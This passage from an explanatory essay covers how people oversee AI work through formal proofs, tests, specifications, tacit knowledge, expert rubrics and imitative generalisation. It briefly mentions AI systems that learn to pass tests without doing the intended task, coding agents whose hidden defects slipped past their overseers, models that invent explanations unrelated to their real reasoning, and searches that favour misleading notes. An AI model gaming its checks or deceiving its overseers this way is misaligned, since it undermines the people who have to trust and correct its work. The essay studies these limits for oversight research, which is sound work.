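| The fluid at the start | At rest | Already moving |
| Does the fluid blow up? | Yes | Yes |
| Proof in Lean? | Yes | Yes |

An outside force is a push or pull on the fluid, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles it. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which allow a smooth force. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no force on it always keeps moving smoothly, and the September result did not settle whether they are true. In OpenAI's solution the fluid starts at rest, so without the force it would never move.

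The November result is stronger, because having no force is the simplest case of having a smooth one. In the September result, the breakdown still comes from the fluid's own motion, because the force stays smooth while the fluid's speed grows without limit. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both teams built on, had earlier produced blow-ups in related equations, but with forces that weren't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. The word "smooth" therefore matters as much as "force", and a headline that says "solved" leaves out both.

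Reading the formal statement would show what had actually been proved, but only to someone who knew to check and could follow the definitions. Those definitions can mislead. In Lean's version of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 equals 0, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that no customer's balance, meaning deposits minus withdrawals, can fall below zero. If the system defines balances as natural numbers, the proof takes one line and holds even if the bank lets every customer overdraw. Lean would accept the proof, and the manager who asked for it might not notice the problem.

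Even so, Lean leaves people much less to check. The agents that produced OpenAI's proof sent one another 2.7 million messages, and nobody has to read them to know that the theorem is true. A mathematician needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. Alpöge has also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it, including working out its strategy.

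People who want to use the steps of a proof need more than this. Bastounis and colleagues found differences between OpenAI's written proof and the Lean version. In one place, the paper controls the size of a function using four additional derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on), while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other because Lean checked something else, though they don't say it is wrong. This matters to a researcher who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the fluid can blow up.

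They also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This result concerns the worst cases, and people translate plenty of ordinary statements without trouble. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, since someone then has to check that translation.

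A proof checker also can't show how a system obtained its result. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's models for his earlier work with Alpöge, and according to Quanta Magazine he appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work. OpenAI says neither saw the work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The proof is equally valid either way, so an overseer who cares how an AI system behaved has to investigate that separately.

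### Tests and what they leave out

The same gap between what someone asked for and what they meant is usually wider in software. Suppose a client wants a program that sorts a list of names, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The client also has to specify that the output must contain the same names as the input, which few people would think to mention because it seems obvious.

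Tests are also limited to the inputs somebody tried. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a set of 100 random tests has a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. Experienced programmers do better by picking awkward cases. For a program that calculates drug doses, they might try a patient whose kidneys have failed, but someone has to know that kidney function affects the dose. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the people overseeing coding agents tested the code, but not in the ways that would have exposed the hidden defect. An AI system may also learn to pass the tests it sees during training without doing what their author wanted.

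A rebuilt program avoids most of this, because the original serves as a complete specification. Two identical files contain the same instructions for every input, including inputs nobody thought to test, so they also share any bugs. If the new program behaves like the old one but doesn't match it byte for byte, the overseer has to rely on tests again. A client who wants something new has no original to compare it with.

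The gap between what users want and what the specification says is largest for new software. In the website experiment with a simulated user, even the best plans missed many of the user's requirements, so a website could pass every test based on those plans and still lack much of what the user wanted.

### Reviewing decisions instead of code

One response is to have people check the specification and leave the code to machines. Gholinejad (2026) argues in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* that much of what makes code correct is in neither the code nor its tests. A project's staff may know why a program stops retrying after a certain number of attempts, which unit another team uses for a quantity, or which approach they already tried and abandoned. Even the most capable AI agent can't infer a decision that left no trace.

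Gholinejad proposes that people approve written *decisions* and *contracts*, which are short and change less often than the code. A contract is an agreement about what one part of a system must provide to another. Automatic checks then compare every code change with the approved decisions and contracts.

The case for this rests on a simple model of agents working faster than people can read. Suppose each change relies on five recorded facts, each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date, and a reviewer who reads a change based on an outdated fact catches the problem 80% of the time. About 23% of changes then rely on at least one outdated fact (1 − 0.95⁵). If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and the agents make 100, about five of the affected changes get through. If the agents make 1,000, reviewers can read only a tenth of them, and about 208 affected changes get through.

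An automatic check that covered all 1,000 changes and caught 90% of the affected ones would reduce this to about 23. Keeping the records current enough that only 1% of facts were out of date would bring it down to about five again. Gholinejad chose these percentages for illustration, and a change built on an outdated fact isn't always wrong. The model also overstates how well the automatic check works, because the check can't catch an outdated record unless something has already flagged it.

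There is some evidence that written records go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub and found that about 49% had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations within the project, 9.5% to 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how he counted. A missing location doesn't prove that the instruction was wrong, but it suggests that nobody had kept the file up to date.

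Gholinejad has built a tool for working this way but does not report measuring whether it helps. In the tool's first version, an AI agent carries out one of the main checks by following a written procedure, so the check depends on how reliable the agent is. The proposal is also more useful to overseers who lack time than to those who lack background. A shop owner can approve a decision to refund customers within 14 days, but would not know whether a payment system should retry a failed request three times or ten, or that careless retries could charge a customer twice.

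### Work that has no mechanical check

A mechanical check needs a definition of success that a program can apply, and even in mathematics some questions have none. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) lists judgements that graduate students should learn to make, including whether a claim is well posed, whether a definition captures the intended structure and whether an analogy is sound. It suggests examining students on these directly, for instance by asking them to find a missing assumption or to compare several formal versions of one sentence. A person needs these skills to see how the September theorem differs from the November one. If students need graduate training to acquire them, then confirming that a formal statement is the right one is a job for experts.

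Many tasks outside mathematics and software have no formal statement. Examples include diagnosis, research planning and legal strategy, which depends on how a particular judge and opponent will react. Advice on how a hospital should divide its budget depends partly on what the people concerned value, and they may disagree.

Software can still check parts of such work. For the drug answer, it can confirm that the cited studies exist, that the quotations match their sources and that the arithmetic behind the dose is correct. It can't confirm that the dose is safe for the person who asked, because that depends on other illnesses and medicines they may not have mentioned, and on how a doctor would weigh them.

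## Tacit knowledge and how it is passed on

A doctor reading the drug answer may feel that something is wrong with the dose before working out what. This is *tacit knowledge*, knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea mainly in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

### Knowing more than one can tell

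In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) writes that he can ride a bicycle and swim but can't say how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. Recognising things is similar. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells an example in which people can pick a familiar face out of a million others without being able to say how. The police used to give witnesses a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines for building a likeness. The kit worked only because witnesses could judge each drawing against the face they remembered, and they couldn't explain how they did that either.

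Polanyi's explanation is that a person attends *from* many particulars *to* the whole they make up. The witness relies on the nose and hairline but thinks about the face. Polanyi's 1966 paper *Logic of Tacit Inference* calls the particulars the *proximal* term and the whole the *distal* term. Some particulars are too faint for anyone to notice, but a person can notice others by looking for them, so relying on something tacitly isn't the same as being unconscious of it.

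But looking for them can spoil the performance. A pianist who starts watching their fingers may falter, because they are now attending to their fingers instead of to the music. Practising a hard passage finger by finger can still help, as long as the pianist later stops thinking about the fingers.

If experts can't fully describe what they do, beginners have to learn it some other way. Polanyi thought they could learn it through apprenticeship. According to an essay about him in the London Review of Books, he believed that wine tasters, tea experts, medical diagnosticians and scientists all need long experience under a master. A trainee radiologist, for example, looks at hundreds of scans beside someone who can already read them.

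Polanyi also had a political reason for saying this. In the 1930s the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and other left-wing British scientists wanted the state to plan research, as the Soviet Union did. Polanyi replied that no planner could direct work that depends on judgements nobody can fully write down. Mary Jo Nye, who wrote a book about him, argues that opposing such planning was the main purpose of his philosophy of science. This motive doesn't make him wrong, but examples like the bicycle can't show how much tacit knowledge matters in research. Sociologists' later fieldwork is better evidence for that.

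### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying physicists in the early 1970s, came to think that Polanyi's term covered three kinds of knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates them by what keeps people from putting each into words.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could share but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that the other person needs to know. A cook writing out a recipe might forget to mention that their oven runs hot.

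*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.

*Collective* tacit knowledge is held in a community's practice. A cyclist in traffic has to know when a driver's glance means "go ahead", and the meaning of a glance differs between cities and changes over time. Collins's own example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but someone still has to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and remain acceptable, which depends on what people in that society expect of bread.

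Collins thinks people could in principle write down the first two kinds. Somebody only has to say the relational knowledge. For somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, scientists can work out the physics and engineers can build a machine that does it. But a description of how to balance wouldn't teach anyone to ride, because the rider would fall off before applying it. On the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, the rider might have time. So even when someone can write knowledge down, others can't always learn it by reading.

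Collective knowledge, by contrast, can't be made explicit as far as we can foresee, according to Collins in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, though he allows that some genius may yet find a way. Even algebra seems to depend on it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) points out that the letter *x* means the same thing whether it is written in chalk or ink, on a Tuesday or a Friday. A capital *X* may mean something else, and the *x* in one equation needn't equal the *x* in the next. A list of such rules grows longer and more confusing without ever covering every case. Pupils can learn to solve equations in a particular week, but their ability to use symbols can't be traced to any such period.

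The three kinds usually come together, and they all feel the same to a learner, who needs contact with somebody who already knows.

### Laboratories that copied a laser

*The TEA Set* is mainly about a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

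Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Often one visit wasn't enough. The people who passed on the skill had all built a laser themselves, and he heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one.

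Some of the missing knowledge was simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a big, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the lead up to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had been to another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show how long the lead could be.

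The experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

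They didn't talk partly because of rivalry. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article shows that a team has done something but never gives enough information for others to do it. Another scientist claimed to have told visitors the truth and nothing but the truth, though not the whole truth. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the builders didn't fully understand their own lasers. One of them had four theories of how the device worked, all contradicting each other. Collins admits that he picked a favourable case, since the field was new and depended on building things.

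### A measurement that took twenty years to repeat

Collins found a clearer case in the 1990s, when physicists were choosing a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space. They wanted a material with a high *quality factor*, or Q, meaning that it rings for a very long time when struck. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million until 1999, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

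*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University finally managed to measure the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the ringing dies away. Almost any mistake drains energy from the crystal and makes the measured Q too low.

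In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Russian left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a value above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the piece wasn't as good as he had said.

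The Glasgow physicists went on believing him because they had watched him work and seen his predictions about the apparatus come true. An outsider might have taken what he said for an excuse. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after a week they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

Collins sorts what they learned into five kinds, an earlier and finer classification than the three in his book:

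| Kind | Why the learner hasn't been told | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | A poorer vacuum will do for trial runs, which halves the pumping time |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to hear it | Hanging the crystal on a very short thread saves many wasted attempts |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it or demonstrate it | How much grease to leave on the thread |
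| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | Some effects of the thread's material and the way it is clamped |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, like speaking grammatically | None, since both groups already shared the general culture of physics |

Several of these examples fit more than one kind. The best known is the grease on the thread. A Russian book had mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important, but no one could say how much to use. The Russian visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him and found that only some people's skin had suitable grease, so they recorded in their notebook whose they had used.

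They said they learned patience most of all. Before the visits, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they were tempted to accept it. The Russian would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result.

Trust had to come before success here, because without it they would probably have given up. The trust turned out to be justified in the case Collins describes, but the same trust could keep a group working for years on a result that was never real. It was reasonable for sapphire partly because the Russian claim broke no known law of physics and errors in this experiment usually lower Q instead of raising it.

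### Skills that can be lost

Knowledge that passes only from person to person can disappear when nobody learns it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this could happen to nuclear weapons design, although people often say the weapons cannot be uninvented. In their view, textbook physics would survive disarmament, but the skills of experienced designers might not. A country that wanted the weapons back would then have to do something closer to reinventing them than looking them up.

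Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with designers. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, reports that the Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the first American design. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from a spy, and several British scientists had worked on the original. Both countries still took longer than the Americans had. Missing skill was not the only cause of the delay, because the Soviet Union also had to build up an industry in a country that the war had devastated. American designers insisted that large computer programs had not replaced human judgement, and only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained.

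MacKenzie and Spinardi use "uninvented" in a qualified sense. They don't claim that losing the skills would make such weapons impossible, and they warn against complacency about people willing to take short cuts.

### Learning to talk like an expert

Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans describe a kind of expertise between an outsider's ignorance and the tacit knowledge gained through years of apprenticeship. Someone with *interactional expertise* is fluent in a field's language and judgements but cannot do its work, which takes *contributory expertise*.

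*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of notes on their classification, lists three lower levels of expertise. The lowest is *beer-mat knowledge*, such as knowing how a bishop moves, which doesn't make anyone a chess player. Next is *popular understanding*, which is good enough for settled science. The highest of the three, *primary source knowledge*, comes from reading a field's own papers. Such readers can still misjudge the field because they don't know what its members consider important. For instance, someone who had read all the early articles on the TEA laser wouldn't have known that several of the laser's builders thought those articles more misleading than helpful.

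People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among specialists and talking with them. This can be enough for some kinds of judgement; for example, an architect who has never laid a tile can still recommend tiles.

Collins tested the idea on himself. He had been studying gravitational-wave physicists since the 1970s but couldn't do their research. As the journal *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered a set of questions about the field, and nine researchers in it tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven were unsure, and the other two chose Collins.

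This is good evidence that an outsider can learn to speak as a specialist does. But the test was small, with one sociologist who had decades of practice and nine judges who read short written answers. He also didn't have to find a mistake in anyone's experiment. A person might explain well why the grease matters and still not notice that there is too little on the thread.

### Novices in a laboratory

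*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that they could misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Apart from safety training, nobody showed them how to do anything in the laboratory.

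The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

Other results were more favorable to the AI models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, which just missed statistical significance (p = .059). When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed each of 21 steps. An analysis planned after the fact pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

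The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones might help more.

The trial doesn't show that the AI models supplied the explicit knowledge and that the novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge. Neither group had a teacher, so nobody knows how many would have finished with one. In the DNA assembly task, the models often made factual errors, giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. The task that was supposed to depend most on tacit skill, keeping cells sterile and judging their health by eye, went better than expected. People usually learn this from a mentor,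 but more than half of the group without AI managed it without one.

Video may be part of the reason. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach this sort of skill better than text does. If so, some of what Collins calls ostensive knowledge can spread without a visit. But people learning from a video still have to discover their own mistakes, whereas the Russian physicist in Glasgow could warn that a change would make things worse before anyone tried it.

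### Tacit or merely unrecorded?

A sceptic could say that most "tacit" knowledge is just knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down. The laser case supports this fairly well. "Keep the lead from the capacitor short" works as a written instruction, and Collins now says that a lot of what the laser builders knew was relational. By 1974 one journal article on the laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American laboratory that tried to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. Even the sapphire result may not have required a visit, since an Australian group briefly reported reproducing it independently in July 1999.

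Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, took the objection further. Polanyi had used a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: people who know what they are looking for don't need to search, and people who don't know wouldn't recognise it if they found it. Polanyi concluded that researchers must have a tacit sense of the answer in advance. As Chuma and colleagues recount, Simon replied that they need only a way to produce candidates, a test for recognising a solution, and some rules of thumb that they can state. The Jacobian counterexample fits Simon's account because anybody can test it.

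Chuma and colleagues reply that the test leaves out how the searcher decides where to look. In AI systems that search for proofs, that sense of where to look is in the model's learned settings, and nobody has put it into words. This seems right about discovery, but it doesn't count against Simon's point about recognising an answer where a good test exists.

Collins replies that, in practice, unrecorded knowledge is exactly like the deeper kinds until somebody records it. The learner doesn't know what to ask and the expert doesn't know what to mention, so people can only bring it out gradually. Each new experiment also adds details that nobody yet knows are important. The fact that this knowledge could in principle be recorded is therefore little help to someone who has to work from today's record.

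Others think a better record would never be enough. Tsoukas (2002) argues that people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do. He objects to the view of the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi, who held that people can convert it into explicit knowledge through metaphors, analogies and models. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a skill like butchering an ox is impossible to write down because every movement depends on all the others at once. But equations routinely describe that sort of dependence.

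Polanyi argues that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, because a reader has to know how to apply an instruction, and further instructions raise the same problem. This argument is hard to refute, but it applies to every document, including adequate ones, so it doesn't help anyone judge how much a particular record leaves out.

Collins suggests that experimenters report how hard the work was, which would be useful even when they can't put the skill itself into words. In his invented example, a team writes that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven runs. A reader still wouldn't know how much grease to use, but would know that six failed runs are no reason to give up.

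## What written checks and arguments leave out

A pharmacist could help the health editor by writing a checklist for answers about drugs. The items might include whether the answer mentions kidney disease, gives the highest safe daily dose and explains when to call a doctor. The editor can apply every item without knowing pharmacology. But the next answer may contain an error that the pharmacist didn't think to list, even though they would notice it at once.

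### Turning judgement into a rubric

A checklist like this is a simple *rubric*, a written standard that lets other people or AI systems grade work roughly as an expert would. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI makes more elaborate ones. Its staff interviewed senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, for several hundred hours. Besides asking for general principles, they showed the experts answers from AI systems and asked what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds.

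A small group then turned the recurring patterns into draft standards and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. Other experts used the finished standards to label a set of answers. Finally, the company adjusted an AI judge to match those labels as closely as possible.

Forum AI first tried this on AI systems' answers about the news. To judge neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that begins with the type of request. If a user asks for the case for one side, making that case counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. A layperson who only looked for balance would get this wrong, so the flowchart does convey some expert knowledge.

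| What the judges decided | Agreement between two experts (α) | AI judge's match with the experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | .83 | .81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | .69 | .97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | .72 | .86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | .65 | .79 |

The first measure, α, is 1 if two experts always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. F1 is 1 for a perfect match, and missed cases and false alarms both lower it. Agreement about political lean was just below .67, the minimum that Goldfarb and colleagues had set.

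Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write rubrics for source quality from a short description of the task and some unlabelled examples. The judge built on the experts' standards picked out mostly the same bad sources as the experts, with an agreement of .79 on a scale where chance gives 0. The agents' rubrics scored .30 and .03. The researchers suggest that experts draw tacit distinctions that are hard to infer from examples. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a source counted as "bad" if it fell into the experts' own bad categories, which the agents had never seen. An equally good expert with different categories might also have scored poorly.

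Some of the experts' judgement never reaches the AI judge. When experts disagreed about an answer, a senior expert or a majority vote decided the label, so the labels don't show which cases were contested. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to record that in future. The AI judge also matched the experts' ranking of single sources (a correlation of .76) much better than their ranking of whole answers by sourcing (.37). The drop may be partly statistical, because an answer's score is an average over its citations, and averages tend to be closer together than individual scores.

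A rubric can also do better than the expert who inspired it. The psychologist Paul Meehl found in 1954 that simple mechanical rules often predicted outcomes better than clinicians who relied on unstructured judgement. One reason is that a rule treats identical cases identically, whereas a tired clinician may not. Meehl also described an exception, in which a formula predicts well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Overriding a good rule improves the results only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree, and experts tend to see more exceptions than there are.

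This makes it important to know when to trust an expert's intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views on this question, agreed on two conditions in 2009. The environment has to contain regularities that a person could learn, and the expert needs long practice with feedback to learn them. A hospital pharmacist who sees how patients respond to their doses may well meet both conditions. Someone who forecasts world politics decades ahead feels just as sure but meets neither condition.

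Leaving an intuition out of a rubric loses little unless the intuition meets these conditions. When it does, the loss may be large, but the feedback that trained the expert can also reveal it. The hospital could compare the checklist's results with the pharmacist's judgments and see which better predicted harm to patients. The hard cases are those where experts may have learned something real but feedback is too slow or sparse to confirm it.

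### Judgements passed through assistants

Decomposition, which gives each judge only a fragment of a task, can lose tacit knowledge even without a rubric, as one critic of Christiano's approach argued in an online discussion. Suppose the founders of a technology company want a chief executive who is brilliant, technical and "a hippie at heart". They would recognise the right person but find it very hard to explain the last requirement to a recruiter with a business degree.

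In the critic's other example, someone tries to help an awkward friend who goes on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and reads from them when he is stuck. It's easy to tell him to stop, but hard to convey what is wrong with the slips well enough that he will also avoid similar mistakes. The critic would expect a judgement that depends on this sort of understanding to be badly distorted after passing through many well-meaning assistants who lack it.

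The defender replied that these examples show how much people know implicitly, but not that an AI system must share that knowledge to be safe. A system could misjudge a chief executive without causing a catastrophe. The defender thought that subtle, well-intentioned mistakes with catastrophic results would be rare, while the critic thought they would be common in broad, open-ended tasks. They agreed about narrow tasks. Playing Go doesn't require a human sense of things, and proving theorems and doing a lot of engineering probably don't either. The critic also accepted that a broad task would be safe if people could break it down entirely into such narrow tasks.

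So they disagree partly about whether broad tasks break down that way, and their intuitions can't settle the question. Ought's film-review experiment somewhat supports the critic, though its judges lacked only the rest of the text, not an expert's background knowledge.

The reply is also less reassuring for ordinary oversight than for preventing catastrophes. The health editor wants to know whether the dose is right, and even an ordinary mistake could kill a reader.

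Assistants could leave out less if they passed on doubts they can't explain. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 drug answers are wrong, and a pharmacist glances at all 1,000 and marks 50 as "odd" without giving a reason. If 20 of those 50 are wrong, a marked answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 1% for an unmarked answer and 3% overall. The editor can act on the marks without knowing the reasons for them, but can't learn whether they predict errors unless somebody later finds out which answers were wrong.

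### When the AI system can't explain what it knows

An AI system can have the same trouble as the pharmacist. A model trained on millions of medical records may correctly predict that a patient will react badly to a drug because the case resembles thousands of others in some way that nobody has named. If the model has to defend the prediction in a debate, it may have no argument, or may make up one unrelated to how it reached the prediction.

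Christiano proposed a way around this in 2020, called *learning the prior*, which Barnes explained in 2021 as *imitative generalisation*. The AI system would find knowledge that people can use, and people would then make the predictions.

Barnes illustrates it with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow, and the task is to name the breeds in new photographs taken elsewhere. An ordinary image classifier might learn that snow means husky, which fits all the labelled examples and fails on the new ones. A person would find that rule absurd, but might not know what a husky looks like. The method combines the person's good sense with what the system can learn from the photographs:

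1. The system proposes a set of notes, called z, such as a description of each breed.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are, before considering the photographs.
3. People use the notes to predict the breeds in the labelled photographs, which shows how well the notes fit.
4. The system searches for the notes with the best combined score.
5. People use the winning notes to label a sample of the new photographs, and a second model learns to imitate those labels so that it can do the rest.

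In symbols, the system looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P stands for people's judgements, xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ its correct label. The first term rewards notes that people find plausible, and the second rewards notes that help them predict the labels.

The second model's training examples come from the new photographs, so it no longer has to apply a rule learned on snow to a city. People can also label a few more of the photographs, chosen at random, to check its work.

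The result depends on the balance between how plausible a note is and how well it predicts the labels. Suppose people find "huskies look like wolves" a thousand times as plausible as "a dog on snow is a husky", but give the correct label a probability of 90% with the first note and 100% with the second. After 50 photographs, the sensible note is still ahead by a factor of about five. After 100, the snow rule leads by a factor of nearly 40, because its small advantage compounds with each photograph. A sensible note therefore stays ahead only if it is detailed enough to predict almost as well as the shortcut.

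Tacit knowledge causes trouble for methods that rely on written notes. A paragraph can describe a husky, but notes that held everything a medical model has learned might run to millions of pages, and some of it may be impossible to put into words. Christiano suggested that people could consult such notes through AI assistants, using amplification or debate to answer questions about them. The method then depends on the procedures it was meant to improve on and shares their trouble with obfuscated arguments.

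A powerful search might also find notes that score well because they mislead people, for instance by making a false theory sound plausible. People's sense of what is plausible can also be wrong. Someone from 1850 would have given quantum mechanics a very low score, and only a great deal of data could have outweighed that score. Nobody has yet found a format for the notes that can hold what a large model has learned and that human judges can still use.

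### Two tests of AI systems as researchers

Some research is easy to score. For example, if an AI system is looking for ways to make a model flatter its users less, people can measure how often the model still flatters them.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a judgment for which there is no such measure. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

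At first, when a researcher preferred one proposal over another, colleagues shared that preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, researchers agreed with people outside the discussion 68% of the time, counting only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

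The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, and every other model was within that range. The true range is probably wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

Some of the models' mistakes were fairly mundane. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite written instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one, accuracy rose by 17 points. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 already scored 69%.

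Showing models examples of the researchers' choices helped some models but not others. In their explanations, models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. They had found a pattern in the choices without learning the judgement behind them, and a non-expert studying an expert's past decisions might do the same.

Readers of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the comparison was unfair to the models, because only the researchers had discussed their scores. A co-author replied that a model able to reason at length should use that time well without a staged discussion, but agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than researchers who have talked to each other. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so fast. This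 seems a serious problem, because 17% of the disagreements that the study traced arose from somebody misreading the proposal. A fifth came from researchers valuing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and nearly a quarter from different expectations about what would work.

The 77% also measures agreement among people, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded. The ten researchers came from two organisations in the same small field and may share its current preferences. It's doubtful that they have had enough feedback, by Kahneman and Klein's standard, to judge reliably which safety research will matter in five years. This test can't show whether a model that disagrees with them has better or worse judgement.

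A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six AI models with what scientists published in 2026. The models had been given the scientific literature up to 2025. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which found that the AI proposals fell furthest behind in expected chance of success and came closest in presentation. The published papers had an advantage because researchers tend to abandon failed ideas before publishing them. Still, presentation is the quality non-experts can judge best, so an overseer who relied on it would miss most of the difference.

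### Carlsmith on evaluating research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to work out how much of this should worry people who want AI systems to do alignment research. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some research by whether a number goes up or down, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Ordinary science takes more interpretation, but researchers can keep correcting it with experiments and mathematics. Those methods don't help much with what he calls *conceptual research*, where people can only think about whether a claim is right. Relativity, though a deep idea, wouldn't count as conceptual in this sense because it made predictions that others could test.

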